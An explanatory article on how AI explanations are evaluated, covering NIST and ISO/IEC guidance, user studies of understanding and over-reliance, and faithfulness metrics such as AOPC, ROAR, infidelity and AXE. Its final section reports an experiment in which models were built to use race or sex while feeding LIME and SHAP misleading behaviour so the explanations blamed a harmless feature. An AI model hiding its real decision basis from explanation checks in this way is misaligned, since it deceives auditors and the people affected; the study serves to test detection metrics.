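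The framework asks organizations to document what they do not measure, which may be its most useful provision for explanation accuracy. A bank might record that it tested whether applicants understood the reasons in its refusal letters, but did not measure whether those reasons matched how the model made its decisions, because the vendor gave it too little access. An auditor would learn more from that record than from a fidelity score with no account of how the bank calculated it.

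NIST treats what an organization "will not" measure the same as what it "cannot" measure. A company that skips a test because it is expensive satisfies Measure 1.1 as fully as one that faces an unsolved scientific problem, as long as it writes down a reason. NIST sets no standard for what counts as a good reason.

Other parts of the framework make the fallback somewhat harder to abuse. Measure 1.3 calls for regular assessments that involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. Under Measure 3.2, organizations consider how to track risks that have no metrics yet. NIST also cautions that being unable to measure a risk does not make it either high or low. In the Playbook's advice on risk tolerance under Map, NIST goes further and suggests that an organization consider not going ahead with a system if its risks are prohibitively difficult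 to map. NIST does not make that suggestion under Measure 1.1, where it would apply to a system whose explanations nobody can check.

### The revision and a draft on documentation

NIST is revising the framework, and a notice on the Playbook's pages says the Playbook will be revised afterward. As of mid-2026, the project's web page, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, listed no draft of the revision, so there was no public indication of what would happen to Measure 2.9.

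In August 2026, NIST released a related draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, where TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organizations to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. This continues NIST's policy of leaving the choice of metrics to the organization.

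NIST AI 300-1, a draft from July 2026, includes an entry for explainability. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) proposes standard fields for describing datasets and models to the public. NIST took comments on the draft until September 16, said that the next revision might be the final one, and plans to submit the final version as a proposal for an international standard.

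The basic template for models has eight fields, none of them about explanations. A more detailed default version adds an "Explainability and Interpretability" field, where developers can describe any efforts to ensure that people can understand and interpret how the model produces its outputs and reason about what it would have done in other circumstances. The field is optional, which Amironesei and Dunietz define as carrying no particular expectation that anyone will fill it in. It is in the design section, not the evaluation section, so it covers what the developer tried but not whether it worked.

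The draft also covers only a model's architecture and parameters, not the system around it. It therefore probably wouldn't cover a separate program that generates post-hoc explanations for a loan model.

Amironesei and Dunietz cover knowledge limits better than explanations. They recommend describing a model's limitations if the developer knows of likely uses for which it is technically ill suited, and reporting limits that evaluations have revealed and that users might not notice. As with Map 2.2, a developer can follow these recommendations even if the model never abstains.

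### The international specification on explainability

The subcommittee that may receive NIST's documentation draft belongs to two international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It has already produced a technical specification on explainability, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (ISO/IEC TS 6254, 2025). The specification describes methods and advises on when to use them, partly to help organizations comply with legal requirements. Its clause on evaluating a system's explanations is about two pages long, compared with about 25 pages on methods for making a system explainable.

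NIST separates explainability from interpretability. ISO/IEC uses "explainability" to cover both, because people in the field use the words inconsistently, and defines it by whether a given audience can understand the reasons for a system's behavior. This definition is close to NIST's Meaningful principle.

In a draft circulated in March 2025, ISO/IEC defines an explanation as an understandable expression of either a rationale or a justification, a distinction that NIST's definitions lack. A rationale identifies what affected the system's decision, while a justification is information that would be sufficient for choosing that decision, whether or not the system used it. Suppose again that a lender's model approves an applicant because of her ZIP code, and the lender cites her steady income. If steady income is a good enough reason to approve a loan, the lender has given a justification,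 which counts as an explanation under the draft but would fail NIST's test of explanation accuracy.

The draft also defines "behavioural accuracy" as how well the outcomes implied by an explanation match the system's actual decisions. This is easier to test than whether the explanation gives the real cause, but a false explanation can score well. If nearly everyone in the favored ZIP codes has a steady income and hardly anyone elsewhere does, "steady income" will predict the model's approvals very well, even though the model doesn't use income.

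## How can one test whether people understand an explanation?

NIST suggests in its risk framework that organizations test explanations with users, but it does not describe a test. In their report on the four principles, Phillips and colleagues review the methods researchers have used for the Meaningful principle. Most are of three kinds. In a simulatability test, people predict what the model will output. In a task test, they make decisions with and without the explanation, and the researchers compare the results. In a rating test, people say how good they find the explanation. These tests often give conflicting results, because people can like an explanation they have misread, or understand a model well and still make a mistake by following it.

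Some researchers count a model's rules or features instead of testing people, assuming that smaller models are easier to understand. A count is easy to obtain, but it can't reflect differences in what a data scientist and a loan applicant understand.

### Predicting the model's output

Simulatability tests take two forms. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the model's output for it, then predicts the output for a changed input. For instance, someone might learn that a model rejected an applicant with $20,000 of debt, then predict its decision if the same applicant had $15,000 of debt.

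A test that asks people to predict a model's output doesn't work if the explanation reveals that output, as LIME explanations usually do by including the model's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided this problem by explaining some cases and testing people on others. They worked with 32 undergraduates and two kinds of data, movie reviews that a model labeled positive or negative and personal records from which a model predicted whether someone earned over $50,000. In the forward test, the students studied 16 cases with the model's outputs and predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and predicted again. Hase and Bansal also balanced the cases in which the model was right and wrong, so that students couldn't score well by giving the correct answer and ignoring the model.

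Before they saw any explanations, the students predicted the model's output correctly about 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for records. LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points for records, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 20, but by only 1 point for reviews. Explanations that pointed to a similar known example raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points. This result and LIME's result for records were the only statistically significant ones among the 20 comparisons Hase and Bansal made across five methods. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20, so the evidence for either method is weak. The confidence intervals were also wide, so the study could have missed moderate benefits from the other methods.

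People who can predict a model's output may still use the model badly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression. In the first experiment, everyone who had a model received the same predictions. The researchers varied only whether the model used two features or eight, and whether people could see its weights. Participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

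People who saw the weights of the two-feature model best predicted its output. But they did not follow the model's estimates significantly more closely than people who had the eight-feature model with hidden weights, although the model's estimates were better than their own. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's estimates for them were much too high. People who could see the weights corrected these errors less than people who could not.

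Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that information overload was the cause and that the weights distracted people from the apartments' odd layout. Their later experiments fit this idea. People with visible weights corrected the model better when they made their own estimate before seeing the model. When the researchers added a note pointing out the unusual apartments, the disadvantage of visible weights almost disappeared.

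Phillips and colleagues summarize the study as showing that people may simulate a less transparent model better. That was true of the eight-feature model, whose output people predicted worst when they could see all its weights. When the model had only two features, seeing the weights helped people predict its output.

Even a perfect score on a simulatability test doesn't show that the explanation is true or that people know what the decision means for them. For example, people can predict the lender's decisions well from the false explanation "steady income" when it really uses ZIP codes.

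### Decisions with and without an explanation

Most explanations are meant to help someone decide, and a task test comes closer to measuring whether they do. Its result depends heavily on what the researchers count. Suppose a woman answers 100 yes-or-no questions with advice from an AI that is right on 80 of them. Without explanations, she agrees with the AI 70% of the time when it is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. With explanations, those rates rise to 90% and 65%.

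| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice she accepts (out of 80) | 56 | 72 |
| Wrong advice she rejects (out of 20) | 12 | 7 |
| Her correct answers (out of 100) | 68 | 79 |
| Share of the AI's errors she catches | 60% | 35% |

Her accuracy rose by 11 points, and a developer could report that alone as an improvement. But she now accepts 13 of the AI's 20 errors, up from 8. Researchers call this over-reliance, or following an AI when it is wrong. She would also have scored 80 by agreeing with the AI every time, without reading anything.

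Psychologists have a standard way to separate the ability to tell two kinds of cases apart from a general readiness to say yes. Applied here, it gives

d′ = z(agreement when the AI is right) − z(agreement when it is wrong)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Her d′ is 0.52 − (−0.25), or about 0.78, without the explanation, and 1.28 − 0.39, or about 0.90, with it. So she has become only slightly better at telling good advice from bad. Most of the change is that she agrees more, in 85 cases instead of 64.

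More agreement helps only if the AI is right often enough. The explanation raises her accuracy by 20 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 25 when the AI is wrong, so it improves her overall accuracy only if the AI is right in more than 25/45, or about 56%, of cases. If the AI were right half the time, the explanation would lower her accuracy from 65% to 62.5%.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, a 2021 paper on teams of people and AI. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right, and the teams did no better than when people saw only the recommendation. Making explanations persuasive doesn't seem to help either. In an exploratory analysis, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that 30% of people who saw only an AI's predictions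 were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with persuasive ones.

People can understand an explanation and still do poorly on a task test. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyzes two experiments by calculating the difference in people's accuracy with and without explanations. Explanations reliably helped people spot deceptive texts but hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative. In the second task, the explanations contained little useful information that people didn't already have, so a person could understand them completely without becoming more accurate.

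### Lay people and physicians diagnosing skin conditions

The dermatology study that Columbia DBMI described, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, shows how much these results can depend on the audience. Its preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), reports one experiment with 623 lay people and another with 153 primary care physicians.

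Each lay participant judged whether the spots in 12 photographs were melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer, or nevi, ordinary moles. The AI was right about 10 of the 12. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of assistance. One group saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The other three groups also saw, respectively, a Grad-CAM heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, and a few written reasons from GPT-4V, a language model that can read images. Half the participants made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and half saw the AI's first.

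With the AI's help, average accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The change depended on whether the AI was right, and written reasons had the largest effect in both directions:

| Assistance | All cases | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +4.8 points | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

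Written reasons look like the best explanation by overall accuracy, but people who read them also lost the most accuracy when the AI was wrong. Compared with the AI's answer alone, written reasons raised accuracy by a further 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by a further 6.5 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, written reasons would do worse than the answer alone if the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

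The differences in the table between written reasons and the bare answer were not statistically significant, either when the AI was right (p = 0.18) or when it was wrong (p = 0.11). But the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice was significantly wider with written reasons, by 11.3 points (p = 0.03). The evidence therefore supports the claim that written reasons made people's performance depend more on whether the AI was right. It is weaker on how much the reasons helped or harmed people in each case.

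Average accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes people stopped making. Accuracy rose by 11 points on ordinary moles but by only half a point on melanomas, a change that was not significant. The AI mainly reduced false alarms, which are usually less serious than missed cancers.

Lay people had trouble judging the quality of written reasons. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people gained roughly 9 to 12 points more from written reasons than from the similar images or heat maps. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual mole for a melanoma, and the written reasons included the fact that its two halves did not match. This asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, so a layperson had little reason to doubt the diagnosis.

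The diagnoses came from a separate image classifier. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4V each photograph with the classifier's label and told it to explain that label, even when the label was wrong. GPT-4V had no information about how the classifier worked, so its reasons justified the label but did not describe how the classifier reached it. The prompt also told GPT-4V to list only criteria it was certain of, which the researchers acknowledge may have made it sound more confident. The experiment shows how people react to fluent reasons of unknown accuracy, but not whether they would over-rely as much on an accurate account of how the classifier reached its label.

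The physicians had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, chosen from hundreds of skin diseases. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The AI's answer alone helped them most (+25.8 points) and written reasons least (+17.7), the reverse of the order among lay people, although the difference was not significant. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any kind of assistance.

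Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist bad advice. They may be right, but the accuracy of people who start at 11.5% cannot fall much. A physician who would have been wrong anyway and adopts a different wrong diagnosis from the AI has followed bad advice, but their accuracy does not change. The two experiments also used different tasks, so the researchers gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They counted people as deferential if they were correct only when the AI was correct, and found more deferential people among the students than among the physicians. But this measure also counts someone as deferential if they ignore the AI and can diagnose only the cases it gets right.

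One benefit of written reasons was that physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. But among physicians who received written reasons, the deferential share was 19 points higher when they saw the AI's diagnosis before making their own. Final accuracy did not differ significantly with the order in either experiment.

### Results across many studies

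Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They measured each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' averages divided by a typical spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

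This last result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about whether people understand an explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. The woman with 100 cases also did much better with an explanation than people did alone, mostly because she agreed more often with an AI that was better than she was.

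In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analyzed 74 earlier studies to see whether people had a chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only 10 studies included conditions that told participants the right answer after each case. When people had explanations but no such feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but its interval (−0.18 to 0.48) included zero. None of the studies varied feedback at random. Still, the difference is large enough that a test without feedback may poorly predict how people would use an explanation after months on the job.

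### Satisfaction is not understanding

Ratings are the easiest results to collect. The best-known instrument is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale by Robert Hoffman and colleagues. Xu and colleagues took four statements from Hoffman's work, including "The explanations help me understand how the AI system works". A participant who agreed with this after reading GPT-4V's reasons would have been mistaken, because those reasons contained nothing about how the classifier worked.

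Users' ratings of explanations can be very favorable. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) studied a tool that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorized to help diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They showed 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians the tool's results for real patients, with and without SHAP values. The clinicians interpreted the SHAP values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments. In all 240, they said the values improved their understanding of how the algorithm produced its result, and all 30 preferred the display with them.

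The 235 correct readings are evidence that clinicians can read the display, which many studies do not collect. The unanimous ratings are less useful, because a question that everyone answers the same way cannot be used to tell a good explanation from a mediocre one. Watson and colleagues' main outcomes also did not include whether clinicians made better decisions or noticed when the tool was wrong. In the apartment experiments, the people who understood the model best were not the best at catching its mistakes.

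Hase and Bansal found that students' ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them in the counterfactual test. An explanation that combined several methods was among the best rated but did not clearly improve the students' predictions.

One study, however, suggests that people have some sense of whether explanations help them. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of fetuses from ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw an AI's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw an explanation, though this further drop was not significant. Some did worse with explanations, but those who said the explanations had helped them tended to be those who had improved (a correlation of 0.74). Ten people is a very small sample, though, and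 on average the explanations made them significantly more confident without making them significantly more accurate.

Medical research still relies heavily on what clinicians say about explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* reviews studies of medical imaging. Of the 33 that measured understandability, 25 reported a positive effect, often from ratings of clarity. One study with mixed results found that how well clinicians understood explanations often differed from how well they thought they did. Only six studies measured effects on safety, and two of those found harm. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* covers 20 studies of imaging at the bedside or in the field. Only two showed explanations to the people using the system, and neither checked whether they understood them.

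### What a test of meaningfulness must report

A lender that wants to show that its loan officers understand its scoring model's explanations should test loan officers and report how experienced they are, since skills such as numeracy affect what people take from an explanation. It should compare officers who see the model's score and the explanation with officers who see only the score. A comparison with officers who have no model would mix the effect of the explanation with the effect of the score.

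The lender should then report how well officers predict the model's decisions on new applications, including ones the model gets wrong. It should also report the accuracy of the officers' own decisions separately for cases where the model was right and where it was wrong, because average accuracy is not enough, as the example of the 100 cases shows. For comparison, it should give the accuracy of the model alone and of officers alone.

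This requires enough model errors to measure. Each lay participant in the skin study saw two errors, and a model that is right 95% of the time would average fewer than one in 12 cases. The lender can deliberately add errors and then weight the results to match the model's real error rate, but officers who notice many errors may trust the model less than they would at work. The report should therefore state how many errors officers saw, whether they learned the right answers, and whether they decided before or after seeing the model's advice.

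The lender should also show how much results varied between officers, because the average can improve even when the explanation made some officers do worse. It should report satisfaction ratings in a separate column, as evidence of whether officers will want to use the explanations. None of these measures tests whether the explanations are true.

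## How is explanation accuracy measured?

A test of explanation accuracy has to involve the model itself, because the people who use a model cannot see how it produced its output. Researchers usually have no ground truth to compare an explanation against, since a post-hoc explanation would be unnecessary if they already knew how the model worked. They instead predict what should happen if the explanation is accurate and check whether it does. For example, if a model relied on an applicant's income, hiding that income should change the model's output.

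### One credit denial, three explanations

Suppose a lender's model denies credit if an applicant has high debt or a short credit history. It outputs 1 for a denial and 0 for an approval. One applicant has both problems, so the model outputs 1. A reference applicant, used for comparison, has low debt and a long history, so the model outputs 0.

The simplest way to score a feature is to remove it, here by replacing its value with the reference applicant's. If the lender replaces the denied applicant's high debt with low debt, the model still denies her because of her short history. The output stays at 1, so debt scores 1 − 1 = 0. History also scores 0, because changing only her history leaves her debt high.

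The Shapley value, which SHAP uses, starts from the reference applicant and switches features to the real applicant's values one at a time. Let v(S) be the model's output when the features in group S have her values and the rest have the reference values. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i. Here v(neither) = 0, while v(debt), v(history) and v(both) all equal 1. With two features, each weight is ½, so

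φ(debt) = ½ [v(debt) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(history)] = ½ (1 − 0) + ½ (1 − 1) = ½

Listing the two possible orders gives the same result:

| Order of switching | Debt adds | History adds |
|---|---|---|
| Debt, then history | 1 | 0 |
| History, then debt | 0 | 1 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

A counterfactual explanation would tell her that the model would have approved her with low debt and a long history. Both must change.

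All three calculations are correct, but each is easy to misread. Someone who saw only the two zeros might conclude that neither debt nor history mattered. Someone who saw the two halves might think that paying off the debt would get the applicant halfway to a loan, when that alone would not change the decision. An explanation's accuracy therefore depends partly on what the reader takes it to mean.

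US creditors must tell applicants the principal reasons for a credit denial, and the official interpretation of the rule says these must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons. The procedure groups related features into factors, calculates each factor's Shapley value against an approved reference profile, and lists the factors with the largest values. For the applicant above, a notice with room for two reasons would list both debt and history, whereas removal scores would give the bank no grounds for listing either.

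### Agreement with a stand-in

Some explanations are themselves small models, such as a short list of rules that stands in for a neural network. Surrogate fidelity is how often the stand-in agrees with the model:

fidelity = cases in which the stand-in and the model give the same output / all test cases

Testers measure explanation accuracy with the usual formula for decision accuracy, using the model's outputs in place of the right answers. If the outputs are numbers, they average the squared differences instead. For a local explanation such as LIME's, they create artificial cases close to the one being explained and measure agreement on those.

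Suppose the four possible combinations of debt and history are equally common among the lender's applicants. The stand-in "deny if debt is high" agrees with the model except on applicants with low debt and a short history, so its fidelity is 75%. But "deny everyone" also scores 75%, so a fidelity figure means little without a baseline. And if every applicant with a short history also had high debt, "deny if debt is high" would score 100% without using history.

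Fidelity measures explanation accuracy only if a surrogate model that produces the same outputs as the original also produces them in the same way. Phillips and colleagues cite work showing that an explanation can mimic a model's predictions and still mislead users.

Local fidelity also depends on which artificial cases the tester creates, so that choice partly determines which explanation method scores best. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIME is by definition the best explanation if the tester adds random noise from a bell curve and measures squared error. SHAP is the best for a different way of generating cases.

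### Deleting the most important features

Deletion tests apply the removal idea to a whole ranking of features. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, developed the standard version for saliency maps. They divide an image into squares of 9 × 9 pixels and rank the squares by the importance that the map gives them. They then replace the top square with random colors, record the model's score for its original label, and continue down the ranking. The faster the score falls, the better the map. Their summary number is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

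AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [ f(x₀) − f(xₖ) ], averaged over all images

Here f is the model's score, x₀ is the original image, xₖ is the image after k replacements, and the sum runs from k = 0 to L. If the score starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 over three replacements, the drops from the original score are 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, and AOPC is 1.4/4 = 0.35. If another map ranks the same three squares in a worse order, the score might fall to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3, for an AOPC of 0.9/4, or about 0.23.

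Samek and colleagues tested three kinds of map on 5,040 images from each of three collections, replacing 100 squares per image, or 15.7% of its area. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's score backward through the network and divides it among the pixels, did best on all three collections. Maps based on how much the score changes when each pixel changes slightly did worse than a random ranking on one collection. Sebastian Bach, one of the researchers, had led the work that introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, though the team used the method's existing settings rather than tuning them for the test.

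The researchers explicitly assume that a region is highly relevant if replacing its content in arbitrary ways lowers the score. This assumption can fail in two ways. An image full of colored static is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the image is strange rather than because it has lost something important. The score may also stay the same after an important feature is removed, because another feature is enough to produce the same output. In the loan example, the denial remains after the first feature is removed and disappears after the second, regardless of which is removed first. Both rankings get an AOPC of (0 + 0 + 1)/3, so the test cannot distinguish them.

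For explanations that select a few words or features without scoring them, Jay DeYoung and colleagues split the test in two. Comprehensiveness is how far the model's score falls when the tester removes the selected features, and a large fall is good. Sufficiency is how far it falls when the tester keeps only those features, and a small fall is good. If an explanation of the applicant's denial names only her debt, both falls are 0, which is the best possible result for sufficiency and the worst for comprehensiveness.

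### Removing and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how serious the problem of strange images is. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, with a uniform color, and an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new classifier trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still in the pictures, but the original classifier had never been trained on pictures like these.

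Remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, addresses a flaw in tests that remove pixels without retraining the model. Researchers use an explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average color, and train new models on the altered images. If the method found the pixels that matter, the new models should perform poorly. To show why retraining is needed, the researchers used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and tried the worst possible ranking, which placed those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone and the removals reached the informative ones.

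Hooker and colleagues applied ROAR to three image collections, which meant creating 540 altered datasets and training five models on each. These are some of the results for ImageNet with 90% of pixels replaced, where lower is better:

| How the researchers chose the pixels | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.53% |
| Edge detector, which ignores the model | 65.94% |
| Gradients | 66.75% |
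| Integrated gradients | 68.20% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, based on gradients | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, based on gradients | 10.41% |

A gradient is how much the model's score changes when a pixel changes slightly. Integrated gradients add up these changes as the image goes from black to the real one, and guided backpropagation discards negative signals as it works backward through the network. All three methods did worse than picking pixels at random. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the maps for 15 noisy copies of an image, did far better.

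Later work casts some doubt on that success. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR persistently favors blurry maps. This bias may have helped SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, whose maps tended to cover whole objects rather than scattered pixels. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), Klein, Lüth and colleagues tested SmoothGrad and VarGrad with other metrics and found no substantial gain in explanation accuracy.

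ROAR also tests a different model from the one that needs explaining. Suppose a lender's model relies on ZIP codes, but income would predict repayment equally well. A model retrained without ZIP codes would switch to income and lose no accuracy, so ROAR would give a low score to an explanation that correctly named the ZIP code. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide one another's importance, and they measure at several levels of removal to detect this. They also warn that, unless testers recalculate the importance scores after each retraining, ROAR is unsuitable for simple rules of the form "A or D" with redundant features, such as the lender's rule about debt and history.

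### Infidelity

Rankings ignore the size of the scores. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a measure that uses them as predictions. If the tester changes the input x by an amount I, the explanation's scores Φ predict how much the output f should drop. Infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

INFD = E [ ( I · Φ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

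E is the average over the changes the tester chooses, and I · Φ multiplies each feature's change by its score and adds up the results. A perfect explanation scores zero on this measure.

In the loan example, write 1 for each problem the applicant has and 0 for its absence:

| Change | Real drop in output | Drop predicted by removal scores (0, 0) | Drop predicted by Shapley values (½, ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
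| Remove high debt | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Remove short history | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Remove both | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Infidelity, all three equally likely** | | **⅓** | **⅙** |

The Shapley values have the lower infidelity here. But if the tester removes only one feature at a time, the removal scores have an infidelity of 0, which is perfect, and the Shapley values have ¼. With all three changes equally likely, scores of ⅓ for each feature would have an infidelity of 1/9, lower than both, although no standard method would produce them.

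No pair of scores can reach zero on all three changes, because infidelity treats the effects of features as if they add up, and in the lender's rule they do not. A poor result can therefore mean either that the scores are bad or that no set of scores could describe the model well.

Yeh and colleagues worked out which explanation has the lowest infidelity for a given set of input changes. Shapley values are best for one set, and gradients are best for tiny changes to one feature at a time. A report of an infidelity score therefore needs to state which changes the tester made and how likely each was.

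### Sensitivity to small changes

The same researchers defined max-sensitivity, the largest change in an explanation when the input moves by no more than a small distance r:

SENS = max ‖ Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x) ‖, over all inputs y with ‖ y − x ‖ ≤ r

The double bars measure the size of a difference. In practice, testers try many random inputs near x and record the largest change they find. A low value is supposed to be good, since people may distrust a system that gives two almost identical applicants quite different reasons.

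However, low sensitivity is weak evidence of accuracy. Yeh and colleagues note that an explanation that is the same for every input always gets a perfect score of 0. The measure also assumes that the model treats similar cases for similar reasons. If the lender counts debt above $20,000 as high, two applicants with long histories, one with $19,900 of debt and the other with $20,100, get opposite decisions, so accurate explanations of those decisions should differ.

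Yeh and colleagues therefore suggest reducing sensitivity only moderately. They averaged explanations over slightly altered copies of the input, which lowered both sensitivity and infidelity in most of their experiments.

### Scrambling the model

An explanation of a model should change if the model does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the saliency maps before and after. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network to memorize the shuffled labels with more than 95% accuracy, and compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

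The comparison uses standard similarity measures, such as the rank correlation between two maps, which is 1 if they order the pixels identically and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. An accurate method should give low similarity. Gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, because their maps hardly changed even when every layer was random. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in a picture without using a model.

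With integrated gradients, the bird in one test photograph was still recognizable in the map after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers, so a person would probably have seen nothing wrong. But the scores had largely lost their original signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the label. With signs included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the scrambling began.

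These tests can only rule methods out, because a map that changes when the weights change may still be wrong about both models. Whether a method fails also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes custom tasks in which each picture contains several objects but only one determines the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks, producing maps that clearly differed from those for a random network.

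### What the toolkits and benchmarks find

Several free software packages calculate these measures. Quantus, by Anna Hedström and colleagues, is one of the best known. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) describes the six groups of metrics in Quantus: faithfulness, robustness, localization, complexity, randomization and axiomatic metrics. Only faithfulness refers directly to explanation accuracy. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) added a measure to Quantus that compares an explanation's score with the score of the same explanation inverted.

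OpenXAI concentrates on tables of data, such as loan applications. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, used eleven metrics to compare six explanation methods and a random baseline. One metric, the prediction gap on important features (PGI), is the average change in the model's output after small random changes to the features that the explanation ranks highest. For logistic regression, the researchers also treated the model's weights as ground truth, and measured feature agreement, the share of top features that the explanation and the weights have in common. These are their results for 1,000 cases from a home-equity credit dataset, where higher is better on both measures:

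| Method | Feature agreement | PGI |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 1.000 | 0.076 |
| LIME | 0.910 | 0.076 |
| SHAP | 0.195 | 0.045 |
| Random scores | 0.149 | 0.039 |

SHAP looks barely better than chance in this comparison, which unfairly favors gradients. In a logistic regression, the gradients are proportional to the weights, so they match this ground truth automatically. SHAP roughly multiplies each weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average, so if an applicant has average debt, debt gets a score near zero however heavily the model weighs it. That score is sensible for explaining why the applicant's result differs from the average applicant's, which the weights alone cannot explain. Rawal and colleagues object for a similar reason to comparing every applicant's explanation with one fixed list.

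They also tested whether PGI and its counterpart for unimportant features, PGU, can detect deliberate deception. In their experiment, models based their decisions on a protected attribute such as race or sex, but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates, so that those methods would attribute the decisions to a harmless feature. A good metric should rate an explanation based on the protected attribute above one based on the harmless feature. PGI did so in 7 of 10 tests and PGU in 3.

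Their own metric, AXE, passed all 10. It takes the features an explanation ranks highest, finds the real cases most similar on those features alone, and checks whether the model's outputs for those cases predict its output for the case being explained. AXE needs no artificial inputs, so this trick doesn't work against it. But like surrogate fidelity, it measures how well a feature predicts the output, not whether the model used that feature.

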